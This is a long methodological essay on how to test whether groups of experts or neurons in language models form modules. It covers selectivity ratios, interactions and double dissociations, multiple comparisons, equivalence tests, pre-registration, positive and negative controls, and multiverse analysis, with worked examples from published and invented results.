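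Nieuwenhuis and colleagues also warn about graphs that show scores before and after treatment, each with its own error bar. In an ablation test, the same documents supply both scores. If some documents are much harder than others, both bars will be wide, and they may overlap even if the loss rose by exactly 0.2 nats on every document. The error bar should be on the per-document change in loss.

### An interaction in all 17 models, both halves in five

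To show that two removals differ in what they damage, a researcher tests the interaction between removal and axis. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ran both this test and the two separate ones on Chinese and English in 17 models from five families, including Llama and Qwen, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. None of the models has experts, so the researchers removed individual neurons.

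The researchers wrote 44 matched sentence pairs, used 32 to find the neurons for each language and kept 12 for scoring. They ranked the neurons by estimated importance, calculated by multiplying each neuron's activity by the rate at which the loss changes with that activity. They then set the top-ranked fraction to zero and measured the rise in loss on the 12 held-out sentences in each language.

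Write $\Delta_{F,L}$ for the rise in loss on language $L$ after removing the neurons for language $F$. Chinese selectivity, English selectivity and the interaction are

$$S_{\text{zh}} = \Delta_{\text{zh,zh}} - \Delta_{\text{zh,en}}, \qquad S_{\text{en}} = \Delta_{\text{en,en}} - \Delta_{\text{en,zh}}, \qquad I = S_{\text{zh}} + S_{\text{en}}$$

Chinese selectivity was significantly above zero in all 17 models, but English selectivity was significantly above zero in only five. Those five therefore showed a double dissociation, which requires both to be significant. The interaction was significant in all 17 models. The table gives results in nats for five of the models, with the interaction calculated from the rounded values.

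| Model | Chinese selectivity | English selectivity | Interaction | Both halves significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.8 | −0.7 | +9.1 | no |
| Ministral-8B | +6.8 | +1.1 | +7.9 | yes |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.0 | +0.1 | +1.1 | no |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.8 | +3.7 | +6.5 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +8.8 | −4.2 | +4.6 | no |

The results differ because the interaction cancels out any general fragility of one language. Suppose removing any set of neurons raises the loss by 2 nats more on Chinese than on English. This adds 2 to Chinese selectivity and subtracts 2 from English selectivity, but leaves their sum, the interaction, unchanged. English selectivity could then be zero even if removing the English neurons harms English more than removing the Chinese neurons does. Counting only the models where both selectivities are significant would miss such a case.

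But the interaction can be positive even when ablating one language's neurons does more harm to the other language. In seven of the 17 models, ablating the English neurons did more measured harm to Chinese than to English, so Wu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as showing that ablation hurts the targeted language more in every model. In Llama-3.1-70B the difference was 4.2 nats, although its interval includes zero. The interaction is still positive there because ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese so much more than English.

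Twelve test sentences per language is also very few. For the interaction, Wu and colleagues combined the uncertainties of the two halves as if they were independent, but both halves use the same sentences, so the intervals could be too narrow or too wide. The results, including which language shows selectivity, depend on how one ranks the neurons. When the researchers ranked them by how much more active they were in one language than in the other, Chinese and English selectivity were each significant in seven of nine models. They conclude only that most models have some language-specific structure that one can locate.

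### Interactions in Command A+

The published effects from Command A+ give a minimum for several interactions. Removing the Arabic family raised NLL by 1.80 nats on Arabic and by at most 0.43 on any other language, including Spanish. Removing the Spanish family raised NLL by 1.29 on Spanish and 0.43 on Arabic. The interaction for Arabic with Spanish is therefore at least $(1.80 - 0.43) + (1.29 - 0.43) = 2.23$ nats. The same calculation gives at least 1.63 for Arabic with Chinese, 1.12 for Spanish with Chinese and 0.61 for mathematics with code.

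The intervals for the on-target effects extend only a few hundredths of a nat either side of the estimate, or about a tenth for code, so all four interactions are very likely real. Under an interaction test, all five families would count as somewhat specialised, including Chinese, which fails the selectivity test by a wide margin. The interaction shows that ablating two families has different effects, while the selectivity ratio measures how well one family's effect is confined to its own axis.

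Random groups can take the place of a second family. The researcher calculates the damage to Arabic minus the damage to English for every random group, and checks whether the gap for the Arabic family is unusually large by comparison. If Arabic is just the more fragile language, the random groups will show a gap too. Neuropsychologists similarly compare a single patient's gap between two tests with the gaps among healthy people. *Wanted* (2003) proposes formal criteria for such comparisons and bases them on t distributions, which suit small samples such as ten random groups.

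### The worst of several axes

Selectivity depends on the largest off-target effect, and the largest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. Suppose a family has an on-target effect of 1.00 nats and a true effect of 0.30 nats on every other axis. Its true ratio is 0.30, which is below the one-third bar. If each off-target measurement has a standard error of 0.05 nats, the largest will average 0.33 with two off-target axes, 0.34 with three and 0.38 with ten, so the family would usually pass with two and fail with ten.

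In the Command A+ study, each capability family has two off-target axes and each language family has three, counting English. This difference probably has little effect on the verdicts, since the intervals for languages are narrow, but studies with very different numbers of axes aren't comparable. Extra axes can also uncover real damage. Testing the Arabic family on all 48 of the model's languages might well reveal one that is damaged more than English, and the added languages could never make the worst damage smaller.

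The interval rule should require the upper end of every axis's interval to stay below the limit, because the axis with the largest estimate may not have the highest upper end. Suppose removing the Arabic family had raised NLL by $0.43 \pm 0.04$ nats on English and by $0.40 \pm 0.20$ on Chinese. The upper end for English is 0.47, which is below the limit of 0.577, but the upper end for Chinese is 0.60. A researcher who checked only English, the axis with the larger estimate, would pass a family that might damage Chinese too much.

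Even when every axis must pass, each can still be tested at the 5% level. If the damage to one axis really is above the limit, that axis has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the family has at most a 5% chance too. However, good families fail more often under this rule. If each of three axes has an 80% chance of passing, and the results are independent, the family passes only $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of the time.

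The choice of axes matters as much as their number. Portuguese shares much of its vocabulary with Spanish, so removing the Spanish family might damage it badly. If the researcher counts Portuguese as off-target, the family is less likely to qualify as a module. If she leaves Portuguese out, her claim doesn't cover a language that users may care about. She could also put the two languages on one axis and claim an Iberian module. She can defend any of these choices, but only if she makes it before seeing the results.

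Salomone and colleagues compared each family only with axes in its own category. If they had applied the same threshold to all axes, the Arabic family would have passed the point rule only if removing it raised NLL by at most 0.60 nats on each of the mathematics, code and general axes. Their software scores every axis after every removal, so the released results may include the effects on axes in other categories.

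Averaging the off-target effects can hide serious damage to one capability, which might be the one that matters. A family with an on-target effect of 1.20 nats and off-target effects of 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.50 has a ratio of 0.42 by the worst effect but 0.17 by the average, so it would count as selective by the average despite the 0.50-nat effect. Some researchers might still prefer the average because it is less noisy and doesn't grow just because more axes are tested.

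### Several families at once

Testing many families increases the risk that one passes by luck. If six families were all exactly at the selectivity bar and each independently had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 26% of the time. Dividing the significance level by six brings that chance back to about 5%.

The Arabic result would remain significant after a correction for six tests. The effect on Arabic has a standard error of about 0.033 nats. If the effect on English is equally precise, $D$ is 0.17 with a standard error of 0.035, nearly five standard errors above zero. The mathematics result would not remain significant, because it is only about two standard errors above zero on the favourable assumption.

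In *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) object to corrections of this kind. They prefer to estimate all the effects in a single multilevel model, which pulls each estimate towards the average, and noisy estimates more strongly, so extreme results caused by noise shrink without a separate correction. In Command A+, the margins for the five families differ much more than sampling error would explain, so they would shrink little. A rough calculation moves the Arabic margin from 0.17 to about 0.16. Five families are too few to give a good estimate of how much families vary, however, so the approach would be more useful in a study of fifty.

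The number of tests grows quickly when researchers compare every pair. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) removes candidate mechanisms, such as surprisal or sensitivity to sentence boundaries, from the features it takes from language models, and requires the matching deficit to be larger than the others. One of its 300 pairwise tests for a double dissociation passed. If each test had a 5% chance of passing by luck, 15 would pass on average, so a single pass is no evidence of separate mechanisms, and the study draws no conclusion from it.

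Searching through many removals has the same effect. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route and a single mechanism that still produces apparent double dissociations, because lesions vary in how much they hurt each task and the variation follows a bell curve. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 random lesions and records the damage to task 1 minus the damage to task 2. Even if the average difference is zero, about 23 lesions will be more than two standard deviations above it, and about 23 will be more than two below. Picking one lesion from each end gives an apparent double dissociation.

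### Showing that an axis was spared

Many ablation studies call an axis spared when the damage to it isn't statistically significant. Imprecise measurement then makes an axis more likely to count as spared, since with few enough documents no damage is ever significant.

Suppose removing a family raises NLL by 0.60 nats on its own axis, so a threshold of one third allows a rise of 0.20 on other axes. On one of those axes, the measured rise is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10. The 95% interval, −0.05 to 0.35, includes zero, so the rise isn't significant, but it also includes values well above 0.20. Born teaches students to look at the counternull, the value as far above the estimate as zero is below it. Here the counternull is 0.30 nats, which the data support exactly as well as no damage. A rise that large would increase perplexity by 35%.

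Unlike an ordinary significance test, which assumes no effect, an equivalence test assumes the effect is too large to tolerate. The researcher sets the largest tolerable effect before the experiment, assumes the true effect is at least that large, and calls the axis spared only if the data reject that assumption. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors must be below the limit. In the example, the sum is $0.15 + 0.16 = 0.31$, above the limit of 0.20, so the researcher hasn't shown that the family spares the axis.

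With sixteen times as many documents, the standard error would fall to about 0.025. If the estimate stayed at 0.15, the upper bound would be 0.19 and the axis would count as spared, even though the damage would be six standard errors above zero and highly significant. The two results are compatible because the removal would damage the axis by an amount within the tolerance.

A full equivalence test also checks for a large improvement. A modularity claim needs only the upper limit on damage, although an axis that improves a lot after a removal deserves an explanation.

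The interval rule is close to an equivalence test because it requires the upper end of the interval for the off-target effect to be small, so a non-significant effect isn't enough to pass. This is one of the better features of the Command A+ study. Testing whether $D$ is above zero works the same way, but it allows for the uncertainty in both effects without being too strict.

In both cases, however, the tolerance grows with the on-target effect. The Arabic family passes even though removing it harmed English, because the harm to Arabic was so much greater. With an absolute limit of 0.10 nats on damage to any other axis, Arabic would fail by a wide margin. Of the five families, only mathematics, at 0.08, would have a measured effect below the limit, and with a standard error of 0.02 it still wouldn't pass the equivalence test. The effects on languages and on capabilities come from different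 kinds of text, so using one limit for both is a simplification. But an engineer who plans to delete a family cares more about the absolute damage to everything else than about its ratio to the intended damage.

### What a double dissociation leaves open

Even if the statistics are sound, finding that two removals clearly damage different axes does not mean that the network has a separate part for each. Plaut's network for abstract and concrete words had no such parts, and *Commentary on Thomas* explains how it still produced a double dissociation. The network learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning, represented as a set of features. Concrete words had more features, so they made better use of the recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, and depended less on the feed-forward connections. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but damage to either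 set did more harm to the kind that relied on it more.

Mathematics and code in Command A+ could be related in the same way. Both might use both families of experts, with mathematics relying more on one and code more on the other. The interaction between them would be exactly as large.

Even in a system made of separate parts, a double dissociation may not identify them. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system whose parts were known, and argues that double dissociations in such a system typically won't reveal its parts.

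Dunn and Kirsner (2003) took up this question in *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, and other researchers responded in the same journal issue. One response, by Kadlec and van Rooij, draws on a framework Dunn and Kirsner published in 1988. The response identifies a stronger pattern than a double dissociation, the reversed association, as enough to infer that at least two processes underlie the tasks. In a reversed association, performance on two tasks moves in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. A single process could not produce this pattern if performance on each task always improved or always worsened as that process increased.

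Command A+ shows this pattern for mathematics and code. Removing the code family raises NLL on both axes, but it harms mathematics less and code more than removing the mathematics family does. No rescaling can undo this crossover, so a single quantity, such as how badly the model is broken overall, can't explain the damage on both axes, even if it affects them to different degrees.

At least two things must differ between the removals, but they need not be a mathematics part and a code part. Two shared resources that the tasks use in different proportions, like the connections in Plaut's network, would produce the same pattern. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* recommends a dose–response test, which varies the amount removed and would help distinguish these possibilities. If the mathematics family were a true module,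 removing more of it should steadily damage mathematics and leave code almost untouched. If the two tasks shared it unequally, removing more should start to damage code as well.

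## How to design a test that controls these choices

A good ablation test starts with a narrow claim that specifies the text, the measure and how much damage is tolerable on other subjects. For example, a researcher could test the claim that "Blocking these 16 experts in every layer raises NLL on reference solutions to school mathematics problems more than blocking random groups does, and more than three times as much as it raises NLL on solutions in programming, law and history." The claim "These experts are the model's mathematics module" specifies none of these things, so a researcher could fit it to almost any result.

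This wording specifies the text to collect, the main measure and the axes to score. A claim about pruning would instead need to specify accuracy on realistic tasks as the measure and blocking experts at the router as the removal method.

### Fixing the choices in advance

Pre-registration means recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the results. Salomone and colleagues did this for their families and the point rule, but they don't report registering a main corpus or measure, and their headline result uses the stricter interval rule instead. Their main conclusion is that modules are rare. A stricter rule makes that conclusion more likely, so it isn't the cautious choice here.

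Registered protocols also tend to leave some decisions implicit. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) cites evidence that conclusions can be unstable for this reason, even when researchers follow the protocol. In an ablation test, these decisions might include how long a passage to score, which articles to discard and what to do if the intact model gets nearly every question right.

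A researcher can find gaps in the plan by writing the analysis code first and running it on made-up effects. Whenever the code needs a decision that isn't in the plan, she adds it to the plan. She then deposits the plan, the code, the lists of experts and the random seeds in a public registry that records the date.

A researcher can avoid circular selection by choosing the experts on one corpus and scoring the damage on text from other sources. If subject and notation usually occur together, the researcher also needs corpora that pair each subject with each notation.

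### How much text to score

The amount of text needed depends on the smallest margin worth detecting. The margin is $D = cT - O$, the tolerated off-target damage minus the worst observed off-target damage. Let $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_O$ be the standard deviations of the change in NLL from document to document on the two axes. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true margin of $\delta$ with the direct test on $D$, the researcher needs about

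$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(c^2\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_O^2)}{\delta^2}$$

documents per axis. The 1.96 is the test's threshold in standard errors, and the 0.84 raises the chance of passing it from 50% to 80%.

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a family with an on-target effect of 0.60 nats and a worst off-target effect of 0.15. With a bar of one third, the margin is $0.60/3 - 0.15 = 0.05$ nats. If both standard deviations are 0.3 nats, she needs $7.84 \times (0.01 + 0.09)/0.0025 \approx 314$ documents per axis. Most of the uncertainty comes from the off-target axis, because the bar divides the on-target error by three. She could get the same precision with 126 on-target and 377 off-target documents, a fifth fewer in total.

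Accuracy needs more data. Suppose that removing a family changes 18% of on-target answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, a net loss of 15 percentage points. On another axis the figures are 5% and 3%, a net loss of 2 points. The margin is $15/3 - 2 = 3$ points, and confirming it takes about 875 questions per axis, more than the 500 in all of MATH-500.

The same calculation shows when a margin is too small to be worth testing. The Spanish family in Command A+ passed the point rule by 0.002 nats. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true margin that small, Salomone and colleagues would need at least 200 times as many articles. It would be more sensible to decide in advance that margins within, say, 0.02 nats of zero count as a tie.

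Computing time is less of an obstacle. Testing six families with rank-based p-values requires at least 119 random groups instead of about ten. This would increase the computing time for the Command A+ study from under 30 GPU-hours to roughly 230, if the time grows in proportion.

### What the Qwen3 control tested

A positive control is a case in which the researcher already knows that a module exists. If the test misses it, the test isn't sensitive enough. Salomone and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B as a positive control, and their lists of top experts reproduced the separation between languages and tasks that Bandarkar and colleagues had found.

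That separation concerns routing only. Salomone and colleagues write that they ran the identical pipeline on Qwen3, but they report no ablation result for it. The published control therefore validates the step that finds candidate experts, but not the step that decides whether they form a module. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the control confirms the method detects modularity when it is present.

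An ablation of Qwen3 would also have been hard to interpret, because separate routing doesn't guarantee selective damage and nobody has independently established how selective the damage should be in that model. If a family had failed, either the test or the family could have been at fault.

The Arabic result shows that the ablation step can produce a pass, but not how many real modules it misses. The number missed matters because the conclusion that modules are rare depends on the five families that failed. The step seems to use the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, so it might miss a module whose expert numbers differ between layers. A positive control with such a module would reveal this problem.

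### Models with modules trained in

To validate the ablation step, researchers need a model deliberately trained to have modules, with evidence for those modules that doesn't come from the same test. Ideally, they also have an otherwise identical model trained in the ordinary way, so they can check whether the test distinguishes the two.

The candidates include the models trained to be modular in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) and *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025), and the small models in *MoE Routing Testbed*.

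| Candidate | Experts per layer (active per token) | How training creates modules | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO | 128 (8) | All tokens in a document share a pool of experts | Subjects survive the loss of most other experts |
| Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners | 4 (1) | Labelled examples give each expert a role | Removing the Logic expert harms mathematics |
| MoE Routing Testbed | 32 (4), in a single layer | A fixed rule gives each language its own experts | Routing and overall loss |

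EMO is the closest match to Command A+, with the same number of experts per layer and the same number active. During training, the router averages its scores over all the tokens in a document to select a pool of experts, then routes each token only to experts in that pool. The pool's size varies at random. Documents on similar subjects come to use similar pools, even without subject labels.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the experts that the model used most for a given subject and deleted the rest. With a quarter of the experts left, average accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, and with an eighth left it fell by about 3. In a standard model with the same architecture and training data, it fell by about 10 and 15 points. Keeping random experts soon reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, so the choice of experts mattered.

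This is good evidence that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but an ablation test measures whether removing the group harms performance on that subject and not on the others. Suppose that four of the 16 experts kept for mathematics handle ordinary grammar. The model could do mathematics with those 16 alone, yet removing them would harm every subject. Removing them might also leave mathematics intact if other experts can do the same work. Wang and colleagues don't report removing one subject's experts and scoring the rest.

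EMO's families should be more selective than families drawn up in the same way from the standard twin, but they don't have to reach a particular selectivity ratio for the control to be useful. If they aren't more selective, either the test is insensitive or EMO's groups share too many experts, and the overlap between the groups would help to show which. Wang and colleagues found little separation between subjects in the early layers, so the test should use a separate list of experts for each layer, as they did when choosing which experts to keep.

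They also made a partly modular model by training a standard one on a trillion tokens and applying the shared-pool rule only for the last 50 billion. When only an eighth of the experts were kept, this model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 42.3% to 35.4%, while the full EMO model's fell from 42.8% to 39.9%. A test that put the standard, partly modular and fully modular models in the right order would be more convincing than one that only separated the extremes. Ai2's release announcement, *EMO* (2026), lists the main model, its standard counterpart and the training code, so others can at least compare those two models.

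AlKhamissi and colleagues took small pretrained models and made four copies of every layer, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They first trained the copies on 3,055 examples in which each sentence was labelled with the expert that should handle it, then trained the router, and finally trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples. Removing the Logic expert sharply lowered scores on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the Social expert slightly raised them. Removing the Language expert caused large drops on most tasks.

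The Language expert makes this model particularly useful for checking a test. A good test should show that mathematics depends on the Logic expert, but it should not classify the Language expert as a selective module, even though its designers trained it for language. The evidence that the Logic expert is selective is incomplete because none of the ablation benchmarks is devoted to social reasoning, so they can't show that removing this expert leaves social reasoning intact.

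The model is also very different from Command A+. It has only four experts, each a copy of a whole layer, including attention. When AlKhamissi and colleagues tried standard experts, which share the attention component, clear specialisation did not appear at some model sizes. Passing this control would therefore be weak evidence that a test works when it blocks 16 small experts out of 128.

Researchers know the right answer most reliably in the Routing Testbed, because they set it themselves. A fixed rule restricts the language-specific tokens of each of the eight languages to four of the 32 experts. The other tokens, about half of the total, can go to any expert.

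If a researcher blocks the four Arabic experts in one of these models and leaves the rule in place, Arabic-specific tokens have no permitted expert. She could set those experts' output to zero, or lift the rule and let experts with little training on Arabic take over. Either would probably severely damage the model's performance on Arabic, so the control would be easy to pass.

A harder version would use the testbed's ordinary routers, which learn where to send tokens. The study compares 98 training configurations and measures routing purity, the average share of an expert's language-specific tokens that come from its main language. If the ablation test works, families should become more selective as purity rises. The models have 270 million parameters, so training several is feasible. But the default model has a single mixture-of-experts layer, so no later experts can compensate for a removed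 one, and it covers only languages.

EMO is therefore the best starting point for capability families and the testbed for language families. Tarun and colleagues' Swahili model, which has four designated experts, is another option for languages.

### Negative controls

A negative control shows how often the test finds modules where none exist. Salomone and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run one.

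Shuffling the family labels is an obvious control, and it needs no new ablations if the researcher has scored every removal on every axis, but it is too easy to pass. Any family that does most harm to its own axis will fail when given another label. Removing the Arabic family, for example, harms Arabic more than four times as much as Spanish, so its selectivity ratio would be above 4 if it were labelled as the Spanish family.

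Shuffling the labels on the selection documents before choosing the experts is more informative. The pile labelled "Arabic" then contains a random mix of languages. The researcher uses lift to choose a family of experts for each pile, removes that family and scores the damage on the real axes. These fake families go through the same selection procedure as the real ones but have no true speciality. If some of them still meet the test's criteria for an Arabic module, Arabic may be fragile, perhaps because the model has few backup experts for it.

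The number of fake families limits what this control can show. If none of 20 fake families passes, the true rate of false passes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If none of 100 passes, the upper limit is 3%.

A model that lacks the capability can serve as another negative control. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses GPT-2, which did no better than chance on the study's reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the neurons that mattered for language were separate from those that mattered for reasoning, but the neurons for formal, social and physical reasoning formed separate groups only in larger models. This makes it less likely that the finer division merely reflects differences in vocabulary. If an ablation test found a mathematics module in a model that can't do mathematics, the test would probably be detecting notation.

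EMO's standard twin isn't a true negative control, because an ordinary model may have some modules of its own.

### Choosing which combinations to report

Even a careful plan usually leaves several defensible versions of the test. For such cases, Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis in 2016, in which the researcher repeats the analysis on all the datasets that reasonable processing choices would produce (definition quoted in *IPMAN*, 2026). Others have since extended the idea to choices of statistical model.

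A researcher can display the results as a specification curve, a method Simonsohn and colleagues described in 2020. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) explains that the researcher defines the reasonable specifications, puts their estimates in order and shows which decisions led to each. In an ablation test, the estimates could be selectivity ratios. A reader could then see whether all the low ratios come from one corpus.

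The number of combinations grows quickly. An ablation test with two corpora, three measures, two decision rules, four selectivity bars and two ways of removing experts has 96, and *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) plots a multiverse with 960. Adding a bar or decision rule requires only a recalculation. Adding a corpus or measure requires scoring the damaged models again, usually with the same removals, and adding a removal method requires repeating the whole experiment.

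Running every possible version of a test may not improve it. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) cites recent work in which a smaller set of theoretically grounded models often gave clearer insights than a very large multiverse. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends including only analyses whose causal assumptions someone is prepared to defend. It applied this standard to three well-known multiverses and found that one notorious instability came from analyses that didn't meet it.

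An ablation test should exclude benchmarks on which the intact model scores near the maximum, and text used to select the experts. If the claim is about solving problems, the test should also exclude NLL on the problem statements.

The remaining combinations may still address different questions. Accuracy and NLL can measure different capabilities, so the researcher should report their results separately. She can pool two random samples of articles from the same source because they address the same question. A claim about a broad kind of text may cover several corpora, but she should still show the result for each.

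The share of combinations in which a family passes depends on which combinations the researcher chose to include in the multiverse. Adding a few lenient thresholds could raise that share, so it isn't the probability that the family is a module.

A more useful summary shows which choices change the verdict. For analyses that end in a category instead of a number, *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* proposes mapping which sets of choices give the same outcome and where the boundaries lie. For a family that beats the random groups, the boundary for the selectivity bar under the point rule is the family's selectivity ratio. The family passes at any bar at or above that ratio, so reporting it lets readers apply their own bar.

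If there are many choices, the researcher can show only the most important ones. Under each curve, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) marks only the three choices that most often invalidated the published result.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* shows both the value of varying these choices and the difficulty of covering them all. Ablating the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks from other domains. The pattern held with different shares of neurons and with three ways of replacing their activity. But ablating the neurons for physical reasoning lowered accuracy by 16.0 points within their domain and 4.1 outside it, a ratio of 0.26. These neurons would pass a test that allowed a ratio of up to one third but fail one that allowed only one quarter. The 4.1 is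 an average, so accuracy probably fell further on the most affected task outside the domain.

### The cost of demanding unanimity

Salomone and colleagues advise requiring agreement across corpora, measures and rules. This protects against false modules, but a test that requires every version to agree will also reject many real ones. If a family is truly selective and each of four independent tests has an 80% chance of confirming it, all four will confirm it only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of the time.

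To restore the overall chance to 80%, each test needs a power of about 95%, which takes roughly 60% more documents. Tests that share documents or removals tend to succeed or fail together, so the overall chance usually falls less than calculated here.

Accepting a family that passes any three of the four tests would raise the chance to 82%, but the failed test might be the one that matters most, such as the accuracy test for an engineer who wants to prune the model.

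A better rule is to name one main test in advance, require the family to pass it, and require that none of the other tests clearly contradicts the claim of selectivity. A test clearly contradicts the claim if $D$ is more than 1.96 standard errors below zero. A truly selective family will rarely fail because of the other tests, so the chance of confirming it stays close to 80%. The researcher must also set a minimum precision for the other tests, because a very small test almost never contradicts the claim.

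### One family and eight verdicts

Suppose a researcher tests a family of 16 experts per layer for chemistry, with biology, physics and history as the other axes and a selectivity bar of one third. She scores two corpora (exam questions and textbook exercises) with two measures (solution NLL and accuracy), and applies two rules (the point rule and the direct test on $D$). Removing the family harms chemistry more than removing any of 119 random groups does, on both corpora and both measures, so only selectivity is in doubt.

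The table lists the invented results in order of selectivity ratio, as in a specification curve. Effects on NLL are in nats, and effects on accuracy are in percentage points.

| Corpus | Measure | Damage to chemistry | Worst off-target damage | Ratio | $D$ ± standard error | Point rule | Test on $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | NLL | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 ± 0.02 | pass | pass |
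| Exam | Accuracy | 15 | 3 | 0.20 | 2.0 ± 1.5 | pass | no pass |
| Textbook | NLL | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.06 ± 0.02 | pass | pass |
| Textbook | Accuracy | 12 | 5 | 0.42 | −1.0 ± 1.5 | no pass | no pass |

The family passes in five of the eight combinations. The measure matters most. With the corpus and rule fixed, switching from NLL to accuracy changes the verdict in three of four comparisons. Switching only the corpus or only the rule changes it in one of four each.

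The two accuracy results don't contradict the NLL results, because neither shows whether the loss of accuracy is selective. $D$ is 1.3 standard errors above zero on exam questions and 0.7 below zero on textbook exercises. If the true margin is 2 points, she would need about 4.4 times as many questions for an 80% chance of confirming it. If answers change as often as in the earlier accuracy example, that means about 2,000 questions per axis instead of about 450.

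If she had registered NLL as the main measure, she could write:

> On exam questions and textbook exercises, blocking these experts raises NLL on chemistry solutions more than three times as much as on solutions in biology, physics or history. Our accuracy tests are too small to show whether the model's ability to solve chemistry problems suffers as selectively.

If she had registered accuracy instead, her main result would be inconclusive, and the NLL finding would be secondary. Either way, she could not simply call the family the model's chemistry module.

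### A reporting checklist

- **Claim:** the capability, the text, the measure and the other axes it covers.
- **Registration:** a dated public plan, and a list of every later change to it.
- **Experts:** the selection corpus, the ranking rule and the experts removed in each layer.
- **Removal:** the method, and a check that it worked.
- **Samples:** the smallest margin that matters, and the number of documents, corpora and seeds.
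- **Random groups:** how many, where they came from and what they matched.
- **Controls:** ablation results for a model with known modules and for families drawn up from shuffled text.
- **Effects:** the damage to every axis after every removal, with the uncertainty of $D$.
- **Combinations:** all the defensible ones, the reasons for leaving others out and the choices that change the verdict.
- **Verdict:** pass, clear failure or undecided, with an equivalence test for any axis described as spared.
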